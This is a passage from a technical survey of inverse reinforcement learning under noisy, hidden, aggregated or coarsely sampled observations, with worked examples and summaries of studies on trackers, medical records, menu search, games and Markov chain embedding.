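$$P(\zeta\mid o) \;\propto\; P(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\prod_t P(o_t\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The first product is the probability of the path's choices and transitions under the current reward, and the second measures how well the path fits the readings. The observer averages the features of all possible paths, weighted by these probabilities, and fits a maximum-entropy model to the result as if it were the observed average. Neighbouring readings help a great deal in identifying errors. If one reading puts Alice on the motorway between two that put her on the coast road, and no side road connects the two roads, the middle reading must be wrong.

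The same formula covers gaps in the record. If a reading would have gone missing whatever Alice did, its factor is the same for every path and drops out. But if her phone loses its signal only on the coast road, the gap is evidence that she was there, and the observation model has to include that.

According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Bogert and Doshi in 2014 simply ignored the steps hidden from the observer and averaged features only over the visible states. In 2016 Bogert and colleagues instead used expectation-maximization (EM) to fill in the hidden steps. This uses more of the data but may find only a local optimum. EM fills the gaps partly from the observer's current estimate of the reward, so the filled-in steps can seem to confirm that estimate.

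The repair also can't restore the information lost to the errors. Even when the observer knows the tracker's error rate exactly, estimating Alice's 95% takes about four times as many mornings as with a perfect log.

### Tests with video, sound and blocked views

Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, applied the idea to 92 videos of people walking to cars, leaving them or passing through, filmed in two places. The pedestrians knew where they were, but the observer had only the output of tracking software. The observation model was a Gaussian, meaning that readings scatter around the true position in a bell curve. It appears in the exponent beside the reward:

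$$P(s,u) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_t \big[\theta\cdot f(s_t) + \theta_o \log p(u_t\mid s_t)\big]\Big),$$

where s is the true path, u is the tracker's output and f lists features such as pavement, grass and distance to a car. Setting the weight θ_o to 1 takes the bell curve at face value. Training adjusts the weight, so that an unreliable tracker has less influence. Halving it is equivalent to doubling the variance of the bell curve, so this adjustment can correct a wrong guess about how widely the readings scatter. It can't correct a tracker that always errs in the same direction.

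One study used a learned reward to correct the output of two pedestrian trackers. The first recorded only confident detections and left many gaps. The second left no gaps but tended to drift away from the pedestrian. Combining the readings with the learned reward cut the first tracker's average distance from the true path from 52.1 to 1.4 pixels, and the second's from 19.9 to 5.3. The tracker with gaps started out much less accurate but ended up more accurate, probably because a drifting track can look like a plausible walk. The test fixed each person's start and destination, which makes gaps easier to fill. Training also used example paths, so the study is better evidence that a learned reward can correct a noisy record than that an observer can learn a reward from noisy records alone.

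Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, gave the observer much less information. A robot hidden near a corridor must learn another robot's patrol well enough to slip past, relying mostly on the sound of the patroller's movement. Loudness falls with the square of the distance, so a reading helps locate the patroller, and a rising or falling sound shows whether it is approaching. The observation model therefore depends on both state and action. The researchers fitted a curve to the sound within each time step and used EM, sampling possible paths because there were too many to list.

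They compared the full method with a shortcut that picks the state and action that best explain each sound on its own, then treats the resulting path as the truth. The shortcut was faster, but in simulation the full method's advantage grew as the noise increased. In trials with real robots, the intruder had 30 minutes to learn the route and reach its goal unseen. It succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with the full method, 4 of 10 with the shortcut and 1 of 10 when it set off at a random time. If the full method and the shortcut were equally good, a difference as large as 7 to 4 would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the simulations are better evidence for that comparison.

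The patrol simulations also compared sight alone with sight plus hearing. When the intruder had no microphone and the patroller was out of view, the observation model treated every state and action as equally likely. Adding a microphone helped, even when it was noisy.

*Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (Suresh and Doshi, 2021) deals with misread and hidden steps together. Because EM can be slow and get stuck at a local optimum, Suresh and Doshi search directly for the reward with the highest posterior probability, adding up the probabilities of everything that could have happened during the hidden and misread steps. This extends Choi and Kim's version of Bayesian IRL, which also looks for the most probable reward.

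Their motivating case is a robot on a production line that learns by watching a human worker while objects that can't be removed block part of its view. As Arora and colleagues point out, the method, like Shahryari and Doshi's, requires the observer to know the observation model.

### When the observation model is wrong

Alice's log shows how sensitive the repair is to that assumption. The true error rate is 10%, and the log shows the coast road on 86% of mornings:

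| Assumed error rate | Inferred share of coastal trips | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86% | 1.82 |
| 5% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 12% | 97% | 3.61 |
| 14% | 100% | infinite |

An observer who assumes a 14% error rate will conclude that Alice never takes the motorway and that every motorway trip in the log is a tracker error. Above 14%, no reward fits the log. The observer can't tell which row is right from the log of this one decision, because a driver who takes the coast road 86% of the time and has a perfect tracker would produce the same entries.

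The observer can measure the tracker's error rate by driving a known route with it. Decisions with very high stakes also help, because Alice is unlikely to get them wrong often. If one entry in ten puts her car in the sea, those entries are almost certainly tracker errors.

Arora and colleagues think it may be unrealistic to assume that a robot knows its own error rates, which depend on obscure flaws in its hardware and software. Their robot estimates these rates from the confidence scores that its image classifier attaches to each reading. The robot describes each reading by eight yes-or-no features and assumes that each feature has its own probability of being correct, independent of the others. It then picks the highest-entropy set of probabilities that matches the average confidence scores.

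In a simulated test with 24 onions, half of them blemished, the robot threw away nine, eight of them blemished. With a cruder observation model, learned by treating the readings as correct, it threw away eleven, again with eight blemished. Precision was 89% with the first model and 73% with the cruder one, but the difference is only two unblemished onions. The method also depends on reliable confidence scores, because a classifier that often assigns high confidence to wrong readings would make the robot give them too much weight.

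They also prove a bound on the error in the estimated feature averages. One term in the bound is the error in the observation model multiplied by the number of observation features and the length of the longest recording. With eight features and ten steps, an observation-model error of 0.01 adds 0.8 to the bound, while the largest possible error in the averages is 1. The bound is therefore weak for long recordings unless the observation model is very accurate.

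Another option is to put a prior on the observation model. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) does this for places where other things in view can confuse the sensors, and it also infers the source of each reading.

### Information that nobody recorded

A record can also mislead even when every entry is correct. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, and Treatment B is best for patients with high blood pressure. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and the doctors always choose correctly. But the data set leaves out blood pressure, so the doctors seem to prefer B and to choose wrongly for 25% of patients.

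With β = 1, the observer would infer that B is better than A by ln 3, or about 1.10, for every patient. A machine that acted on this reward would give everyone B, which is the wrong treatment for patients with low blood pressure.

If each patient appears only once, an observer can't tell from the data whether the doctors are careless or know something the observer doesn't. The same ambiguity appears in Rawat and Rust's match between hidden information and deliberate randomness. Repeated decisions for the same patient can help distinguish the two explanations. If doctors slipped at random a quarter of the time, a patient would receive A ten times in a row less than once in a million cases. Such runs would be routine if doctors were giving A in response to blood pressure that stayed low throughout a patient's stay.

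Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors chose well and ask how much information must be missing for that to be true. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, gives each trajectory its own small adjustment to a shared reward:

$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k} \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}.$$

Here x is the recorded part of the state, and r̄ is the reward that all trajectories share. The function κ is close to 1 when x is near a chosen point μ_k and falls towards 0 further away. The number z is a bonus or penalty for taking action a near that point in trajectory n. It counts once per trajectory, however many decisions it explains, which suits missing facts that affect a patient's whole stay.

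The method has two phases. In the first, the observer sets every z to zero and fits the shared reward by maximum causal entropy IRL. In the second, the observer freezes that reward and looks for small values of z that explain the remaining actions. An extra penalty keeps the policy without adjustments close to the one from the first phase, so any improvement has to come from z. In the blood pressure example, the first phase gives B a reward 1.10 higher than A's. The second has to add more than 1.10 to A's reward for the quarter of patients who received A, and little or nothing for the rest.

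Benac and colleagues tested this on simulated agents crossing a square, a simulator of brain tumour treatment with 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy, and 1,684 real intensive care stays of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. In the real data, doctors could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. The percentages below are the shares of actions that the model matched. For navigation, they cover only the places where hidden information mattered:

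| Task and available information | Ordinary IRL | With adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: one hidden yes-or-no fact, one decision | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation: one hidden fact, two decisions | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation: two hidden facts, two decisions | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer: all but one weak predictor | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer: time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
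| Cancer: time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The main result is the size of the adjustment needed in each case. In navigation, the adjustment for one hidden fact was about the same size whether the fact affected one decision or two, and the adjustment for two hidden facts was more than twice as large. In intensive care, adding measurements that barely predict treatment left the size almost unchanged, while adding all the measurements cut it by more than half. The sizes can be compared only within a task because they depend on settings such as the number of points μ_k.

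The high match rates are weaker evidence for the method than they appear, because it fits each trajectory's adjustments to the same actions they are supposed to explain. Large enough adjustments could reproduce any sequence of actions.

The method can also show where information is missing. In the cancer simulator with only time recorded, the large adjustments clustered around months 3, 9 and 22, where ordinary IRL did badly. But it can't recover that information, so an adjustment in favour of Treatment A doesn't show whether the doctor saw low blood pressure or a note about an allergy.

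It also does not test whether the doctors chose well. Even with every recorded measurement, the intensive care data needed adjustments of 5.63. Some of this may reflect what doctors saw at the bedside, but mistakes or differences in what the doctors wanted would also require adjustments. A hospital could still use the number to decide whether to collect more data before training a treatment system on its records.

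### A demonstrator who is uncertain too

Alice knows which road she is on, and the doctors know their patients' blood pressure, but other demonstrators have to act without knowing the true state. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, model such demonstrators with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the demonstrator receives clues about the state and acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

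In a standard example, one door hides a tiger and another hides a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. The demonstrator can also listen, which gives −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After one clue, opening the door that seems safer has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two clues that agree, the chance of being right is 97% and the expected reward is about 6.7. A sensible demonstrator therefore keeps listening until one door has two more clues in its favor than the other.

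Suppose the observer knows where the tiger is and assumes the demonstrator does too. The demonstrator then seems to accept a penalty for needless listening, and about 3% of the time walks into the tiger. The observer might conclude that listening is pleasant or that the tiger isn't so bad. A better record of the tiger's position wouldn't help, because the demonstrator never knew it.

What the observer needs is the demonstrator's clues. With those, the actions, and the probabilities of each transition and clue, the observer can reconstruct the belief b at every step:

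$$b'(s') \;\propto\; P(z\mid s',a)\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s),$$

where z is the new clue. Choi and Kim then use beliefs in place of states in the methods of Ng and Russell and of Abbeel and Ng. This takes much more computation, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so they check optimality only at beliefs that the demonstrator actually reaches. When the observer had the demonstrator's full policy, the best policy for the recovered reward was as good as the demonstrator's in four of five test problems.

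Kitani and colleagues also distinguish the observer's uncertainty from the demonstrator's. Their model allows for an observer who is unsure where the pedestrian is, whereas a POMDP represents only the demonstrator's uncertainty.

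## Trajectories reduced to summaries or recorded too coarsely

An observer can often correct errors in a log by comparing each reading with those next to it. A list of journey times has only one number per trip, so this check isn't possible. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski therefore estimate how probable each recorded time would be under each possible reward, without trying to reconstruct the trips.

### Summing over every possible trip

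In their formulation, the demonstrator follows a trajectory ξ, but the observer receives only σ(ξ). The summary function σ might return the duration of the trip, and it can be random, like a stopwatch that is sometimes off by a minute. The observer knows σ and everything about the MDP except some parameters θ, which usually describe the reward. For N trips with summaries σ₁ to σ_N, the likelihood is

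$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\xi} P(\sigma_i\mid\xi)\,P(\xi\mid\theta), \qquad P(\xi\mid\theta)=P(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The sum covers every trajectory ξ that could have produced the recorded summary. In each term, the first factor is the probability that ξ would produce that summary, and the second is the probability that the demonstrator would follow ξ. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski take π_θ to be the optimal policy for θ, but an observer could use the Boltzmann-rational policy instead. If σ returns the whole trajectory, only one term remains and the formula becomes the usual Bayesian IRL likelihood.

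The sum quickly becomes too long to compute as paths get longer. An agent with four possible moves has about 17 million ways to make 12 moves and about 280 trillion ways to make 24, because doubling the length squares the number. In their tests, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski had to leave out paths of more than 12 steps to keep the exact calculation feasible.

Some summaries don't require listing whole paths. If σ returns only the starting point and the number of steps, the observer can work backwards from the destination and calculate the probability of reaching it from each place in one step, two steps and so on. On a grid of 121 cells with a limit of 110 steps, this takes fewer than 70,000 multiplications. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski list whole paths because they want a method that works for any σ.

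### What journey times reveal about Alice

Suppose Alice now has three routes to work. The motorway takes 20 minutes, and the park and riverside routes take 30 minutes each. The observer knows this but sees only how long each trip took. Over 100 mornings, 40 trips took 20 minutes and 60 took 30.

Let q_M, q_P and q_R be the Q-values of the motorway, park and riverside routes. If Alice is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, then

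$$P(\text{20 minutes}) = \frac{e^{q_M}}{e^{q_M}+e^{q_P}+e^{q_R}}.$$

Only differences between Q-values matter, so the observer can set q_M to 0. A 40% share of short trips then requires e^(q_P) + e^(q_R) to equal 1.5. Many pairs of values satisfy this:

| q_P (park) | q_R (riverside) | Trips of 30 minutes | Trips of 20 minutes if the riverside road floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.29 | −0.29 | 60% | 57% |
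| 0.34 | −2.30 | 60% | 42% |
| −2.30 | 0.34 | 60% | 91% |

In the second row, Alice takes the park route on 56% of mornings and the riverside route on 4%. In the third row, these percentages are swapped. The rewards of the two routes enter the likelihood only through the sum of their exponentials, so the data cannot distinguish the three rows. An observer who starts out thinking that Alice is equally likely to prefer either route will still think so after any number of trips.

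The durations show how the motorway compares with the two scenic routes taken together. The better scenic route must have a Q-value between −0.29 and 0.41, and a longer record would give the ends of that range more precisely. Only the comparison between park and riverside is lost, and a better algorithm can't recover it, but different data can. As the last column shows, a few weeks with the riverside road closed would separate the three rows, even if the observer still recorded only durations. If the riverside route took 32 minutes instead of 30, accurate durations would be enough without a closure.

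Whether a summary loses anything therefore depends on the question and the model. On this map, separate averages for park minutes and river minutes would be a sufficient statistic for maximum-entropy IRL, but total minutes are not, because they add the two together.

### Simulating trips instead of listing them

When the exact sum is too long, the observer can estimate it. For each candidate θ, the observer computes the policy, simulates a number of trips N_MC, and averages over them:

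$$\hat P(\sigma_i\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{N_{MC}}\sum_{n}\frac{P(\sigma_i\mid\xi_n)\,P(\xi_n\mid\theta)}{P(\xi_n\mid\theta)}=\frac{1}{N_{MC}}\sum_n P(\sigma_i\mid\xi_n).$$

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one based on random samples. The numerator is a term from the exact sum, and the denominator corrects for likely trips turning up more often in the simulation. The simulation draws each trip with the same probability that it has in the exact sum, so the two probabilities cancel and the observer never has to calculate them. A traffic simulator is therefore enough, even if nobody can write down its transition probabilities.

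For example, one candidate gives all three of Alice's routes a Q-value of 0. About 667 of 1,000 simulated trips will then take 30 minutes, so each observed 30-minute trip has an estimated probability of 0.667 and each 20-minute trip 0.333. Multiplying these probabilities over the 100 real mornings makes the candidate 38% as likely as the values in the table.

Suppose one real trip took 45 minutes because of a burst tyre. No simulated trip takes that long, so its estimated probability is zero, which makes the product over all the mornings zero for every θ. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski avoid this by adding a small constant, 1/N_MC, to the estimated probability of every observation. The method still works badly when σ can take far more values than there are simulated trips. If σ is the full trajectory, for instance, the simulations might never reproduce an observed path exactly.

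Their other approximation is approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which doesn't calculate the probability of individual observations at all. The observer simulates a data set of the same size as the real one, summarises it with σ, and measures how much the two sets of summaries differ. The approximate likelihood is the probability that this discrepancy, δ, is no larger than a threshold ε:

$$\tilde L_\varepsilon(\theta) = P\big(\delta(\text{simulated summaries},\ \text{observed summaries}) \le \varepsilon \mid \theta\big).$$

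For Alice, δ could be the difference in the number of 30-minute trips, with ε set to 5. About 74% of simulated sets have between 55 and 65 such trips under any row of the table, compared with about 39% under the candidate with three equal routes. ABC therefore makes that candidate 53% as likely as the table's values, when the correct figure is 38%. Setting ε to 0 would give the correct ratio, but then only 8% of simulated sets would match even under the best values, and almost none would in a realistic problem.

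ABC requires only that σ can be applied to simulated behaviour. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also point out in their slides that a single strange observation does less damage, because the comparison covers the whole data set. But the researcher has to choose δ, and that choice determines which features of the data count. A δ that compared only average durations, for example, would ignore how much the durations varied.

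Both approximations require solving a planning problem for every candidate θ. To limit the number of candidates, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski fit a smooth surface to the results so far and use it to pick the next one. With ABC, they set ε to the lowest discrepancy on that surface. Because this threshold depends on how closely the model can fit the data, a model that fits badly everywhere still yields a posterior, so the observer has to check the fit separately.

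### Grid worlds with only a step count

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski first tested the methods on square grids. A simulated agent started at a random cell on the edge and walked to a goal in the centre, with a penalty of 0.05 for each step. Walls of two or three kinds of terrain, such as swamp or forest, crossed the grid, and entering them added a further penalty. The observer knew the map but saw only where each walk started and how many steps it took.

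These step counts were informative because the grid was irregular. From some cells the agent could avoid the swamp with a short detour, and from others only by crossing the forest. The walks began at random cells around the edge, so the observer could compare different trips, whereas Alice's trips all have the same start and destination.

On grids small enough for the exact method, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski found no significant difference over 30 repetitions in how accurately it and the two approximations recovered the penalties. All three beat random guessing. The approximations also worked on larger grids, where the exact method would have taken too long. A shorter paper, *Modelling Human Decision-making based on Aggregate Observation Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017), reported that ABC did better than the exact method. That comparison used each method's single best estimate, whereas the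 longer paper averaged over the whole likelihood, which was more reliable when many values fitted the data.

In one representative grid with two terrains, the observer could determine the ratio of the two penalties but not their size. The true penalties were 0.33 and 0.67. Ignoring discounting, an agent penalized 0.05 per step would walk up to six extra steps to avoid one cell of the first terrain and up to 13 to avoid one of the second. With both terrain penalties doubled, it would walk up to 13 and 26. Few detours on a small grid are that long, so the two agents would nearly always take the same path. When an agent has to cross one terrain or the other, however, its choice depends on the ratio. In other randomly generated grids, the observer could determine both penalties well or neither. A single best estimate would have looked equally precise in all of these cases, but the full likelihood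 showed which quantities were well determined.

### Matching times but not eye movements

The most realistic test used data from people searching for an item in a drop-down menu. Eye trackers are often too inaccurate for small menus, but a computer can easily record the time from opening the menu to clicking. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used a model in which the user looks at one item after another and loses reward for every millisecond. The model had three unknowns: how long each look lasts, how long it takes to select an item with the mouse, and how likely the user is to remember the whole menu after the first look. The observer knew only the completion times and whether the target was in the menu.

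The most probable values were looks of 260 milliseconds, a selection time of 50 milliseconds and an 80% chance of remembering the menu. The posterior also showed which errors could offset one another. For example, longer looks with a better memory predicted nearly the same times as shorter looks with a worse one.

The study that supplied the times had also counted eye movements, which Kangasrääsiö and Kaski did not use in fitting the model:

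| Average per search | Model | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time, target absent | 430 ms | 470 ms |
| Completion time, target present | 980 ms | 970 ms |
| Eye movements, target absent | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Eye movements, target present | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The predicted times are within 9% of the real ones, but the predicted number of eye movements is 26% too low when the target is absent and 41% too high when it is present. In the model, searches that end in a click take longer mainly because the user looks at more items. Real users took about 500 milliseconds longer when the target was present but made only 0.3 more eye movements, which at 260 milliseconds each would explain about 80 milliseconds. The rest may come from using the mouse, since users select an item only when they find the target, and 50 milliseconds is very quick for a selection.

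Completion times couldn't reveal this problem because the model produced the right total in a different way. A designer who trusted it might rearrange a menu to save eye movements when users were losing more time with the mouse. Even a small independent sample of the hidden behaviour, such as eye tracking for a few users, is therefore a better check than another thousand completion times.

### Imitating a player's final score sheet

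Solving a planning problem for each candidate reward is impractical in a modern video game. Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data*, avoid this by training the reward and the agent together. In their game, which has 1,258 distinct actions, a team of three heroes has up to ten turns to defeat its enemies. They recorded 25 people playing ten levels each, but kept only seven totals per level, such as shots fired, hits taken and healing powers used.

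The method borrows from programs that generate fake photographs. One neural network, the discriminator, receives the seven totals from a finished level and estimates the probability D that they came from a person. The agent earns a reward for totals that look human. As it improves, the discriminator trains on its latest attempts and becomes harder to fool. If m is a set of totals and q(m) is how often the agent produces them, the two formulas are

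$$D(m)=\frac{e^{f(m)}}{e^{f(m)}+q(m)}, \qquad r(m)=\log\frac{D(m)}{1-D(m)} = f(m)-\log q(m),$$

where f is the part that the network learns. The agent also receives some random numbers at the start of each level, which let it vary its style of play as different people would.

A perfect discriminator would make e^(f(m)) equal to the frequency of m among the human players. The reward r would then be high for totals that people produce more often than the agent does. So f describes what players typically do, which is not the same as what they want. For example, the agent gets a higher reward when its heroes are shot as often as the players' heroes were, though presumably no players wanted their heroes to be shot.

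The agent reproduced the seven totals better than an earlier method with a fixed, linear reward. It was less successful at things the totals left out:

| | Players, training levels | Agent, training levels | Players, new level | Agent, new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shots fired (used in training) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Average stabs (used in training) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Heroes' health lost (not used) | 31% | 55% | 39% | 70% |
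| Levels won (not used) | 89% | 66% | 91% | 56% |

Here too the summaries match better than the behaviour. The players were almost certainly trying to win, but winning was not among the seven totals, and an agent can fire the usual number of shots at the wrong moments. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues suggest adding totals that describe defence. They acknowledge that their method offers "few guarantees" about overall behaviour, but argue that this matters less for testing games, where designers mainly want to predict the totals.

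### Training a network to do the inference

ABC is an early form of simulation-based inference, which statisticians use when they can simulate a process but can't calculate its likelihood. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes how newer versions train neural networks on simulated data instead of comparing data sets directly. An observer draws many values of θ from the prior, simulates and summarises behaviour for each, and trains a network to estimate the posterior for θ from the summaries. Training is slow, but afterwards the network can produce a posterior for a new person almost at once. Researchers call this amortised inference because the same training is reused for many people.

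The method in *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing* (2023) took three to nine hours to train on a laptop, but then needed only milliseconds to estimate the parameters of a simulated computer user from four observations. In one of the paper's three tasks, each observation was a summary of a whole sequence of small hand movements.

*Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) trained one network for a family of models of how people make quick decisions by gathering noisy evidence until it passes a threshold. The data are choices and response times, so the evidence-gathering is hidden, much like Alice's route. After a day of training on one graphics processor, the network could handle 14.6 billion combinations of assumptions about which quantities vary and what affects them. Its errors were slightly larger than those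 of networks trained for a single model. For one standard model, they were 0.054 against 0.046 on a normalised scale.

Most of this research infers how people decide, not what they want. *Spiking Neural Models for Decision-Making Tasks with Learning* (2025), for example, estimates each participant's learning speed and response threshold. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to IRL. It uses a neural network to predict how a person with given costs, beliefs and perceptual errors would act, then searches for the values that best explain the person's actions. In the simulated cases that had exact solutions, the estimates closely matched them. An IRL researcher could use such methods to estimate a reward along with the limits of the person pursuing it, as Kangasrääsiö and Kaski did for menu search.

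A faster calculation can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same data. Huang and colleagues adapted their network to a model in which people give less weight to options they aren't looking at. Neither the adapted network nor one built for the purpose could reliably recover that weight from the available data. The ambiguity is sometimes temporary. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the posterior for a simulated person's mental limitation first concentrated around two values, 0.4 and 0.6, that lead to similar actions. By step 100, it had concentrated on 0.4, the correct value.

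The observer can also look for situations in which the explanations lead to different predictions, as the flood did for Alice. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, simulated people who click to reveal rewards hidden in a branching tree, with 1 subtracted from their reward per click, and then choose a path through it. The simulated people differed in how far ahead they planned and how many revealed rewards they could remember. A trained network ranked trees of different shapes by how informative they should be about these differences, and no tree was best for every purpose. The network's ranking closely matched that of a much slower exact calculation.

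These tests mostly use simulated people who follow the assumed model exactly. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), the method recovered drivers' biases in realistic traffic scenes, but the same kind of model had generated the driving. With real participants, Huang and colleagues' models broadly reproduced choices and response times in three experiments, but in one the predicted times were off by 110 milliseconds on average. They attribute such gaps to the models, not the network, and treat computing a posterior as separate from showing that the model behind it is adequate.

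When the simulator is wrong, real summaries may also look unlike anything in the network's training data, as Alice's 45-minute trip would, and the network's answer can then be arbitrary. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) is one recent attempt to make networks more robust to summaries that the simulator can't reproduce. This kind of robustness would not have helped with menu search, where the model matched the summaries but got the hidden behaviour wrong.

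### Snapshots that skip steps

A record can also lose information by sampling too rarely. Suppose a night guard named Dan starts in the lobby and decides every ten minutes whether to stay where he is or walk between the lobby and the car park. A camera photographs the lobby every twenty minutes. Dan appears in every photograph whether he moves every time or never moves, so the observer can't tell whether he likes or dislikes walking.

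This also happens with less extreme guards. If Dan moves with probability 0.1 at each decision, he is in a different place from one photograph to the next with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. The result is the same if he moves with probability 0.9. With β = 1, staying is better than moving by 2.20 in the first case and worse by 2.20 in the second, so the observer can't tell which Dan prefers. Someone who ignores the missing step and treats each photograph as one decision would instead conclude that staying is better by 1.52.

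Let P be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy. An observer who looks every ℓ steps can estimate P^ℓ directly, but must take its ℓ-th root to recover P. Aurouet and Patilea (2025) note in *Discrete-time Markov chains with random observation times* that this root may not exist, may have entries that are not valid probabilities, or may be one of several valid roots. They apply their work to tracking banknotes, which turn up only occasionally and at irregular times.

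Their estimator uses the formula P = exp((1/ℓ) log P^ℓ), with the standard matrix logarithm. This formula always gives Dan a movement rate of 10%, even if the guard actually moves 90% of the time. Dan gets no warning of the error, because both rates fit the photographs perfectly.

Impossible probabilities at least show that something is wrong. *Maximum likelihood estimation for nonembeddable Markov chains* (2022) gives a medical example in which researchers have yearly counts of patients moving between stages of a disease but want monthly probabilities. The twelfth root of the yearly transition matrix contained a negative probability. In such cases, Aurouet and Patilea adjust the estimate to the nearest convenient valid matrix.

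Economists have the same difficulty with totals. *Parameter Identification and Inference in Discretely Sampled or Temporally Aggregated Autoregressions* (2026) studies series in which each value depends on earlier ones through numbers called roots. When only totals over q periods are recorded, any two models that fit the record equally well must have roots with the same q-th powers. For q = 2, roots of 0.8 and −0.8 meet this condition, and these numbers describe the two versions of Dan.

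But totals sometimes contain information that snapshots lack. If the camera recorded how many of each two ten-minute periods Dan spent in the lobby, the total would nearly always be one for the restless guard and zero or two for the idle guard. Taking a photograph every thirty minutes would also distinguish them, because the idle guard would have changed places between photographs 24% of the time and the restless guard 76%.

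When the data already exist, the observer needs some other knowledge. The observer could assume that Dan can move at any moment, not just every ten minutes. *Recombination in discrete and continuous time from the viewpoint of Markov embedding* (2026) gives the condition for two states. If a and b are the probabilities of having left each state after one step, such a process is possible only if 1 − a − b is above zero. This rules out the restless guard, for whom 1 − a − b is −0.8. That conclusion would be wrong if Dan follows a ten-minute routine.

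Knowing which moves are possible is often safer. In *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games*, Blevins (2025) revisits Harold Zurcher's decisions about replacing bus engines. Researchers usually assume that people make decisions exactly as often as the data record them, so a monthly log implies one decision a month. Blevins instead lets the manager consider each bus at random moments and estimates how often that happens. The model has 90 mileage ranges and therefore 8,010 conceivable moves between them, but only 178 can occur at any one instant, because a bus either enters the next range or gets a new engine. Ruling out the other 7,832 is more than enough to single out one solution. Blevins also finds that letting the frequency of decisions vary can prevent errors in the estimated costs. In IRL, a map of which places are directly connected can rule out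 impossible moves in the same way.

### Merged states and apparent memory

Suppose Dan now patrols a building by going from the lobby to the first floor, then the second floor, then back to the lobby. His policy needs no memory, since his next move depends only on the floor he is on. But the log records only "lobby" or "upstairs", so it reads lobby, upstairs, upstairs, lobby, upstairs, upstairs. In the log, his next move also depends on the entry before last, because he always stays upstairs after one "upstairs" and returns to the lobby after two.

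An observer who treats "upstairs" as a single state will find that Dan leaves it half the time. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, this means he is indifferent between staying and leaving, although he has a clear preference in each situation. The same error occurs whenever one label covers situations that call for different actions.

Merging states often makes a process look as if it has memory. If Dan really left at random half the time, a quarter of his visits upstairs would last for three entries or more, and none do. The photographs give no such sign of the skipped steps, because under Aurouet and Patilea's assumptions a memoryless process still looks memoryless when an observer sees it only occasionally. An observer who notices the apparent memory can treat the true floor as hidden and infer it from the sequence, as with misread states. A summary such as "upstairs two thirds of the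 night" isn't enough for this, because it would fit both the patrol and a guard who wanders at random.

### Discounting when steps are merged

Merging steps also changes the discount factor. In Alice's original commute, γ was 0.9 for every ten minutes. If her log has one entry per half hour, the discount factor between entries is 0.9³, or 0.729. An observer who keeps using 0.9 between entries is assuming a factor of about 0.965 for every ten minutes, which makes her seem far more patient than she is. Skalse and Abate showed that even a much smaller error in the discount factor can lead to the wrong reward when the form of the reward is unrestricted.

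The rewards within a merged step need discounting too. Three stretches of driving at −1 each are worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 at the start of the half hour, not −3. If the demonstrator makes new choices within a merged step, the merged "action" is a short plan, and the observer has to work out the rewards and transition probabilities for each plan.

Merged steps that differ in length add a complication. Suppose Alice gets a reward of 10 on arriving at work and discounts it by a factor of 0.9 for every 10 minutes of travel. When she sets off, the reward is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.10 if she takes the motorway for 20 minutes, and 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 if she goes through the park for 30 minutes. An observer who treats each route as one step, discounted once, misses this difference and underestimates how much Alice values the park's scenery by 0.81.

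Blevins discounts by elapsed time rather than by the number of recorded steps. A reward that is a short time τ away counts for 1/(1 + ρτ) of its value, where ρ is a fixed rate per unit of time, so the choice of recording interval makes no difference. The observer still has to know ρ, but someone who has only Alice's journey times already has the elapsed times.

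## Totals over a population, without individual trajectories

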